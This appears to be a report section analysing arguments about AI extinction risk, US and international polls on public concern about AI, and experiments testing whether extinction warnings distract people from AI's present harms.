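Some critics doubt that the signatories meant what they signed. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that company heads who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. A signatory could reply that the danger is years away. Company heads could also say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because their competitors would carry on. This is a convenient excuse, but it may be true, and a treaty that bound every company would remove that excuse.

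### How present harms could lead to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without seizing power, if smaller harms build up and weaken political and economic institutions until society can no longer recover from a shock. She calls this accumulative risk, as opposed to the decisive risk of a machine seizing power.

Suppose faked videos have made people distrust official announcements, and automated cyberattacks have made hospitals and power stations less reliable. Then a pandemic begins. Many people ignore the warnings, hospitals lose power, and far more people die than otherwise would have. None of these harms threatens civilisation on its own, so someone who studied each separately would miss the danger they pose together.

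If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing present harms is one way to reduce existential risk. The researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan also argued in *Time* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023). Price and Connelly give the example of algorithms that get people addicted to their devices (*Nature and the Machines*, 2023). If these contribute to a mental health crisis, society will find every other threat harder to deal with.

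Telling such a story is easier than showing how likely it is. Societies have survived wars and depressions that did several kinds of damage at once, and institutions often repair themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kasirzadeh that the gradual harms deserve more attention, but they doubt that those harms would ever be existential.

They also show why caring about both dangers may be harder than it sounds. Someone who fears an uncontrollable AI may want only a few closely watched companies to have powerful models, while someone who fears inequality and the abuse of power may want many people to have them, so that no company or government dominates. A policy that reduces one danger could therefore increase the other. But some policies should help with both, such as making companies disclose how they test their models.

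### When a risk is small enough to ignore

Anyone who says present harms should come first needs at least a rough estimate of how much the same effort could lower the chance of human extinction. Suppose a government can afford only one team of inspectors, which could either prevent 1,000 deaths from faulty medical software or lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, reducing the extinction risk would save 800 lives on average, so the government should choose the medical software. If the team could lower the chance by one in a million, reducing the extinction risk would save 8,000 lives on average and should come first.

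The value of funding work on a risk depends on how much the team can lower that risk. A large risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a small one that is easy to fix. Comparing extinction with a wrongful arrest also requires someone to decide how bad each is.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that planning around the distant future is impractical because the unknowns multiply the further ahead we forecast. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust detailed plans, but it doesn't mean the risk is small.

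Price argues that the more disastrous a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it, a rule he summarises as "big bang, low bar". Emergency doctors follow it when they test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts lean the other way, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would do more damage.

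Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests borrowing a limit from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. He admits the comparison is very crude. Airlines fly about 100,000 times a day, and it isn't clear whether one flight corresponds to a new AI model, a year or a century.

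Price considers the objection that his rule would let anyone stop any project by imagining a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. His reply depends on giving some weight to the experts who supply those probabilities, which seems reasonable given how many researchers share their worry.

The rule is a strong reply to *Nature*'s editors, who wanted people to stop talking about the risk. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they think a false alarm would also do great harm. If governments restricted powerful AI to a few companies and the danger turned out not to exist, they would have concentrated wealth and power for nothing. A low bar for studying and monitoring a risk is therefore easier to defend than a low bar for drastic action.

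Narayanan and Kapoor also call a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that acts against its makers' intentions) a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They consider nuclear war different because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

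This distinction is a good argument for research, but not for treating the risk as small in the meantime. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk from AI is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The overall risk is then 2%, and anyone who has to decide before the research is finished should plan for that. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise rejects putting some risks in a speculative category and then giving them low priority. The astronomers didn't ignore YR4 while its risk was uncertain, even though they could rely on getting better measurements well before 2032. Nobody knows whether research on AI will give a clear answer in time.

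### What each view predicts about public opinion

Surveys and experiments can test what these views imply about the public, but not whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Most of the writers made claims about AI rather than about polls, so only the distraction hypothesis comes almost directly from their texts, and the other predictions in the table are inferences.

A failed prediction would not refute the whole view behind it. For example, AI could still be overhyped even if people stay worried after hearing that it is. Some results would also be ambiguous. If people who worry about bias also worry more about extinction, that may simply be because they worry about everything.

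| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction warnings distract from present harms | People who read about extinction become less concerned about present harms | Their concern about present harms stays the same or rises |
| Extinction warnings help AI companies | Warnings from company heads increase trust in the companies or reduce support for regulating them | Trust falls, or support for regulation rises |
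| AI is overhyped | People fear catastrophe because they overrate AI, so hearing that it is overhyped lowers perceived likelihood | Perceived likelihood does not fall |
| AI is a normal technology | People worry mostly about jobs and other everyday effects, and their concern changes gradually as AI spreads | Catastrophe worries people more than everyday effects do, or concern jumps while use of AI barely changes |
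| The danger is real and needs a plain warning | A plain warning raises perceived likelihood and support for strict policies | People dismiss the warning, or believe it but do not want action |
| Present harms and catastrophic risk are connected | Learning about present harms also raises concern about catastrophe | Concern about catastrophe falls or does not change |

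## How many people worry, and what their poll answers mean

To tell whether warnings change public opinion, researchers need to know how worried people already are. Recent polls give very different figures, but all of them could be accurate because the pollsters asked different questions. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. In a poll for *Politico* that month, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Three months earlier, 27% of voters in The Argument's poll called extinction from AI likely.

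### What recent polls found

In June 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans about AI ending the human race. That August, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick the most likely causes of extinction from a list, and in early 2026 it asked about technology in general. The table compares these polls with the other three and puts the pollsters' words in quotation marks. The figures for the two lowest answers in *Politico*'s poll come from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, but the article's other figures match those in The Express Tribune.

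| Poll | Question | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | How concerned are you about AI causing "the end of the human race"? | 1,112 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 16% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Which of these are "most likely to cause human extinction"? (up to three choices) | 1,128 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 16% chose robots or AI |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 2,177 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat, 26% not very, 19% not at all |
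| The Argument, May–June 2026 | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 2,064 adults, online | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Adults, random telephone numbers | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

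The headline figure depends a lot on which answers a journalist adds together. Almost half of the 73% who were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll were only somewhat concerned. In the four polls that used a scale of concern or risk, between 14% and 38% of respondents chose the strongest answer.

People who fear for human survival don't necessarily expect AI to attack humans on its own. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But an AI system could harm people without coming close to ending humanity, so this result can't be compared directly with those in the table.

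### How the question changes the answer

Quinnipiac asked about AI systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asks about a more definite outcome, AI causing the end of the human race. Liberals were the more worried group in YouGov's September 2026 poll, and the share of them who were concerned was still well below Quinnipiac's 73%, so YouGov's figure for all Americans was almost certainly lower too.

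Besides their wording, the two polls differ in how many people didn't give an opinion. Only about 2% of the people Quinnipiac telephoned gave no answer, whereas 13% of those in YouGov's first poll on the subject, in April 2023, were unsure. Leaving out the unsure would raise the concerned share in YouGov's poll from 46% to about 53%.

People's concern about a risk can also differ from how likely they think it is. Later in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. For AI, 46% were at least somewhat concerned and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. For an act of God, 62% thought it likely but only 42% were concerned. Some religious people may expect the world to end that way without fearing it.

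Naming a particular cause seems to raise concern. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% of participants said they were concerned about the end of the human race. When YouGov asked the same people about nuclear weapons, 66% said they were concerned that these could end humanity. Nuclear war is only one way humanity could end, so anyone worried about it should also have been worried about extinction in general. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

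This may be why asking about "a technology" doesn't produce more concern than asking about AI. Technology includes AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so at least as many people should worry about it as about AI. But 41% were concerned about technology in early 2026, compared with 43% for AI in June 2025. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and opinion may have changed in the eight months between the polls.

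Earlier questions in a survey can influence later answers, but they don't always. In its first poll of April 2023, YouGov mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. Critics complained that this could make people more worried. For the second poll, YouGov moved the question containing that phrase later in the survey, let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, and added the eight other causes. In both polls, 46% were concerned. The changes may have had no effect, or, since YouGov made them all at once, they may have cancelled each other out.

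YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it gave only the case for a pause, and 60% when it gave both sides. Each group had only about 330 people, so a difference of less than about seven points could be due to chance. In the first poll, support had been 69% with only the case for a pause. The eight-point drop between polls, with the same wording, was larger than the four-point gap between the highest and lowest of the three wordings.

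#### Middle options and alternatives

Roser's comparison of five probability samples suggests that most people who choose a middle option would otherwise give a positive answer. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle option, equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, with no middle option, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative share was almost the same in both surveys, but the positive share was nearly four times as large without a middle option. The questions also differ in other ways, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm without being excited about it.

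In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI, so the overall direction is much more certain than the size of the gap. Strong views were also mostly negative in the Ipsos survey, one of the five, where 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

People can have several feelings about AI at once. In a survey that ended in April 2026, YouGov (2026) let people choose as many descriptions as they liked, and 54% said they felt cautious, 47% concerned and 38% sceptical.

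Adding a moderate policy to the list can also make a drastic one less popular. In *Politico*'s poll, people chose between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48% wanted a pause. Quinnipiac University offered four options. Slowing down was the most popular, with 47%, while 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. Supporters and opponents of a halt could each cite one of these polls as evidence of public support.

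The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support varied with the question, from 78% when the alternative was no regulation to 59% when the question was about national-security testing of the most capable models.

That 19-point range isn't purely a framing effect, because some of the questions describe different policies. A voter could reasonably want safety standards without wanting national-security tests. The institute's questions about local data centres are a cleaner comparison, because the wording of the ban stayed the same and only the alternative changed:

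| Alternative to banning a local data centre | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre with no AI-specific rules | 57% | not reported |
| A data centre with mandatory safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Some voters who appear to want a ban mainly object to the absence of rules. The same could be true of some people who tell pollsters they support pausing AI development.

Poll questions that involve no trade-off tend to produce large majorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about growing the economy. Respondents could call all three goals important without choosing between them.

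Support for making AI safer varies with the drawback a poll question mentions. In a *Politico* poll, according to Sputnik, 43% of respondents would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would accept the risks to keep the lead. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

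#### Which age group worries most

Whether the young or the old seem more worried also depends on the question:

| Question | Youngest group | People aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, April 2023) | 60% | 30% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, June 2026) | 55% | 59% |
| More concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 41% | 73% |

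The youngest group is under 30 in the first two surveys and under 35 in the third. Part of the difference may come from the surveys' dates and samples. Older people could also be less comfortable than young people with AI in general but find extinction harder to believe. In 2023, they were less concerned than young people about humanity ending from any cause.

### How the sample changes the answer

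Roser left opt-in panels out of his comparison because their results can be badly biased. Some people join these panels for money and click through the questions without reading them, which distorts rare beliefs much more than common ones. Suppose 10% of respondents choose at random among five answers. This adds two percentage points to each answer and removes a tenth of the real answers. A belief that 40% of people hold will then appear to have 38% support, while one that 2% hold will appear to have 3.8%, nearly double the true figure.

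Careless clicking could have inflated the 17% in *Politico*'s online poll who said "almost certain", but it can't explain the whole figure unless careless people strongly preferred that answer. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the scale and chosen "almost certain" because they were almost certain that a risk exists, without thinking that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

Opt-in panels don't always exaggerate concern. Quinnipiac's random telephone sample produced a higher figure than any of YouGov's opt-in polls about the end of humanity. These polls can't show how much of that difference is due to the sample, because the wording and interview method also differed. To find out, a pollster would have to ask both kinds of sample the same question in the same week.

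The 2.2-point margin of error published for *Politico*'s poll doesn't account for any difference in opinion between people who join online panels and people who don't.

### Whether concern has grown since 2023

Most pollsters ask a question about AI only once, so comparable figures over many years are rare, as Our World in Data notes. An exception is YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race, which it has asked repeatedly. The table combines results from YouGov (April 2023), YouGov (November 2023), the June 2025 article, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* for the late 2024 result.

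| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, too much to be put down to chance given a margin of about four points on the smaller poll. The seven-point rise by June 2025 is probably real as well, since the margin on the change is just under six points. The last three polls taken alone show growing alarm, but concern was slightly lower in the last poll than in the first. The April 2023 poll came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in AI development, so concern may have been unusually high that month.

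Concern among liberals rose 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed. Concern among all Americans therefore probably rose, unless it fell considerably among people who call themselves neither liberal nor conservative.

According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of U.S. adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then held nearly steady at 51%, 50% and 52% over the next three years. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

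People's worries can grow even when the answers to this question stay flat, because Pew asks whether concern or excitement is stronger, not how strong each one is. A woman who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 counts the same in both years. Answers to other questions did change. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), based on an October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults, reports that more Americans worried about AI moving too fast and that expectations for its effects on the environment and schools had become more negative.

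Opinions about AI's effects on daily life changed little in the same period. In Quinnipiac University polls, 55% of respondents said in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September, after company heads had publicly warned about the technology. So people may have become more worried about AI's dangers to society without becoming more worried about its effects on their own lives.

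By 2023, YouGov had been asking people in Britain for six years to name the top threats to human survival. YouGov (2023) reports that the share who named AI rose by ten points that year. Both that increase and Pew's jump are consistent with ChatGPT and the news about it making many people concerned for the first time, but the polls don't separate the effect of ChatGPT itself from that of the news coverage.

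### Differences between countries

Americans are among the world's more worried people, at least about AI in general. Gallup surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and in 34 of them people with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, most expected it to be good for their country.

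*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes high levels of worry in Western countries. Gallup calls one part of this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) explains that people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to be more fearful about the future.

In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, compared with 26% of all Americans. Comparisons like this within a country don't support the conclusion that using AI makes people afraid of it. Wealthy and poor countries differ in many ways besides AI use, including what people have to lose, what the news covers and how much people trust technology companies.

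Familiarity with AI may relate differently to worry about extinction than to worry about AI's general effects. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents, according to MarketingProfs. Frequent users may be more hopeful about what AI can do for society and also more willing to believe that it could become dangerous. Age may explain part of the 2023 gap, if the young people who worried most about extinction also used AI the most.

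International comparisons can also mislead because some of Gallup's results include only people who have heard of AI. In countries where few have, these may be mostly well-educated people who are often online. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that people with less education and people who use the internet less were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Leaving out those who have never heard of AI could therefore make some countries look more optimistic than they would be if everyone knew about it.

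*How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) explains that a question people easily understand in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much.

The choice of question also affects the results of international surveys. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey that also covered 37 countries and came out the same month as Gallup's. Pew found pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality, whereas Gallup found optimism about its effect on daily life, and the same person could easily hold both opinions.

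None of these international results measures belief in catastrophe, and general optimism may not predict it well. In Coleman and colleagues' small online samples, for example, Chinese participants thought human extinction much more likely than Americans did. Researchers would need to ask large random samples in several countries the same question about extinction from AI before they could say where people fear it most.

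### Why people who expect extinction rank other issues first

In the United States, belief in extinction seems to have surprisingly little to do with making AI a political priority. The table starts from the 25% of voters in The Argument's poll who called extinction likely without naming AI as a top-two issue, and fills in the other groups by subtraction:

| | Named AI as a top-two issue | Did not name AI | Total |
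|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not call it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who called extinction likely named AI as a top issue (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4 ÷ 73). These percentages come from rounded figures, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the voters who named AI hadn't called extinction likely, so they were probably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

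One explanation is that many people who call extinction likely don't firmly believe it. They may be expressing a general unease about AI, or choosing the answer that sounds about right. The best evidence for this is a comparison of what people say about one danger at a time with what they choose from a list. In April 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about each possible cause of extinction. In August 2025, it let respondents choose up to three causes as the most likely.

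| Cause | At least somewhat concerned, 2023 | Chosen as one of the most likely, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| A pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| An asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

A quarter of Americans said they were concerned about aliens ending the human race, but almost nobody chose aliens from the list of causes. Some of the concern about AI may be equally superficial. The figures in the second column are bound to be lower because people could choose only three causes, but AI fell much further than nuclear war and dropped below asteroids. So in 2025 most people who worried about AI probably didn't see it as a leading threat to humanity.

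A poll result can stay stable even when individuals don't hold the belief firmly. Carol, the launderette owner, would sound worried in two thirds of interviews, depending on which idea about AI came to mind first. If a pollster interviewed a thousand people like her every month, about 67% would sound worried each time, although many of them would have changed their answer since the month before. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's repeat interviews suggest that people's opinions about AI's effect on the country shift this way to some extent. Researchers haven't used repeat interviews to study belief in extinction.

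Another possibility is that people expect extinction but not soon. In April 2023, 51% of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, from any cause. Only 18% said the same about the next ten years. A voter who thinks AI will destroy humanity in 2300 has no particular reason to make it a priority at the next election. Pollsters could check this by asking everyone who answers "likely" when they expect it to happen.

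Voters may also think that nothing they do will help, but most don't seem to have given up entirely. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 84% of likely voters said Congress should make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed, which people who had given up would be unlikely to say. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them.

Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party is better than the other at handling AI. Someone may therefore believe that the government could reduce the danger from AI but see no way to vote for that. She would then choose between candidates on other issues and leave AI out when a pollster asks what matters most to her.

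Finally, other problems may be more urgent. Voters can name only two top issues in The Argument's poll, and prices and health care affect them every week. This surely explains much of why AI ranks low overall, but it can't easily explain why people who say extinction is likely name AI barely more often than anyone else. If they firmly expected AI to kill everyone within their lifetimes and thought their vote could help prevent it, at least some should have put it ahead of prices.

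The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. They point out that voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. This example shows that an issue's low ranking before an event can be a poor guide to its ranking afterwards, though one example can't establish that opinion on AI will change in the same way.

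## Do worries about extinction and present harms compete?

If people can only worry so much, a campaign about extinction could make them worry less about lost jobs or biased hiring software. Psychologists have studied the general idea since the 1990s, mostly by checking whether people worry less about climate change when another crisis arrives. Hoes and Gilardi ran the main test of whether this happens with worries about AI.

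### The finite pool of worry

In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events, which would explain why many people prefer to get two pieces of bad news on different days. Weber (2006) applied the idea to public dangers in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. She warned that campaigners who raise concern about global warming may lower concern about other risks. Researchers call this effect the finite pool of worry.

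A limit on worry would matter because, in Weber's view, worry makes people act. People who don't feel alarmed about a hazard take no precautions against it, even if they have read the statistics. So if worrying about extinction made people worry less about present harms, campaigns against those harms could lose supporters who still agreed with them.

Some early results fit the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes a study of Argentine farmers in which greater concern about climate change went with less concern about politics. It also cites research from Britain and the United States in which concern about climate change seemed to fall during a recession. But a recession also gives people a reason to play down a problem that would be expensive to fix, so their concern could have fallen even if worry had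 no limit.

### Why worries might spread instead

Worry about one danger could also increase worry about others. In a 1980s experiment, people who had just read a newspaper report of a tragic event gave higher estimates of how often many kinds of bad things happen. A report of a fatal stabbing raised estimates for natural disasters about as much as for murder. A happy story lowered estimates by a similar amount. The reports seem to have changed people's mood, which affected all their judgments. A frightening article about extinction might therefore make fraud and job losses seem more likely too.

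The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that people who experience one danger created by modern society become more aware of others, which is another reason to expect worries to spread. For example, someone who reads that AI companies can't fully control their systems may start to wonder what those companies do with her medical records.

Surveys often find that people who worry about one risk also worry about others. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted Americans from a large probability sample into four groups by how they saw the risks of AI. The largest group was the "Concerned Pragmatists", at 42.8%, and another 29.1% were in "Extreme Alarm". Group membership was also related to how people saw road safety in their own community, which has little to do with AI. In *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, people who felt more emotionally affected by the pandemic also saw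 climate change as a greater risk.

Such surveys can't refute the idea that worry is a finite pool, because some people may have bigger pools than others. Suppose Carol has ten units of worry and her brother has four, and each splits them equally between extinction and job losses. Carol is more worried than her brother about both, so a survey of people like them would find that those who worry more about extinction also worry more about jobs. Then Carol reads an article about extinction and moves two units to it, which leaves her with seven for extinction and three for jobs. To detect this shift, researchers have to question the same people twice or randomly choose who reads the article.

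### Climate concern during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers question the same people before and after a major new worry arose. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021, *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*) had surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, and 1,858 of them answered again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown.

Their concern about climate change had hardly changed. On three of four questions about how serious it was, any change was too small to distinguish from chance. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. They had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. When the researchers asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

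The topics people discussed changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets sent from the United Kingdom. In the year before the pandemic, 0.145% of them contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, the share fell by more than half, to 0.064%, and about 24 tweets mentioned "covid" for every one that mentioned "climate".

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that people have a finite pool of worry from the hypothesis that they have a finite pool of attention. They followed news coverage, social media and people's own reports in cities in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. Attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

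Other studies of climate concern have less consistent results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite one that found a small fall in concern in Norway during the pandemic and another that found a rise across several European countries. In a survey experiment they describe, Europeans who read a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than people who read a message about climate alone. A German experiment found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of stress among young people, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

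People living through a war can still worry about bad weather linked to climate change. In Błaszczyk and Dyczek's random telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 52% said the war had completely changed their lives, yet 49% were rather or very worried about personally experiencing such weather within three years. Without a pre-invasion survey that asked the same question, we can't tell whether more of them would have worried in peacetime.

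British concern about climate change may also have held up because people had known about the problem for decades. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Most people formed their opinions about AI more recently, so a new worry might displace concern about AI more easily. But extinction from AI and bias in AI involve the same technology and often the same companies, so worries about them may be more likely to rise together than worries about climate change and a virus.

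### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, each with new participants. The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers balanced each sample for gender and political ideology. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential threats, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read no headlines.

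Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome; in Study 2, the outcome's likelihood and impact; and in Study 3, all three. Participants in the first two studies rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated every statement.

The table shows how people who read about existential threats differed from people who read nothing. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance, corrected for the number of tests.

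| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
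| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, raising the average rating by 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The average would rise that much if 28 readers in every 100 moved up one point and the rest didn't change their rating. The increase is modest, but the readers saw only five headlines.

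The distraction hypothesis predicts negative numbers in the seven rows about present harms, but six are positive. Only one, the rise of 0.18 in Study 1, is still statistically significant after correction. That rise looks like worry spreading from extinction to present harms, but reading any five alarming headlines about AI might have had the same effect, since the control group read nothing.

### Whether a small fall is still possible

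In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the kind of effect that critics of extinction warnings describe. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may see losing a job as minor, even if she thinks it is just as likely as before. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the result for missing the threshold.

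Study 3 asked the same question of more people and found a rise of 0.11 instead, with an uncorrected probability of 0.45. These two numbers are enough to work out roughly which effects the study can rule out. A probability of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero, where the standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance. The standard error is therefore 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or about 0.146. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

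0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

A fall as large as the one in Study 2 lies far outside this interval. A fall of 0.18 is just inside it, and would result if 18 readers in every 100 lowered their rating by one point. Study 3 therefore makes a large distraction effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

The results of the two studies also differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and Britons may have reacted differently. The longer questionnaire in Study 3 may also have mattered, because everyone in that study, including the control group, rated a set of existential risks. If thinking about extinction makes present harms look small, the questions could have had this effect on the control group and hidden the effect of the headlines. A simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points, which could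 still be due to chance.

The title of Hoes and Gilardi's article says that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms. In their results, they write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which fits the numbers better.

### More likely, or more worrying?

In every group, people rated existential risks clearly lower than present harms for both capability and likelihood. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes the participants as "much more worried" about present risks. But the three main questions were about what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter. None measured worry, and as the polls about an act of God showed, people can call something likely without being concerned about it.

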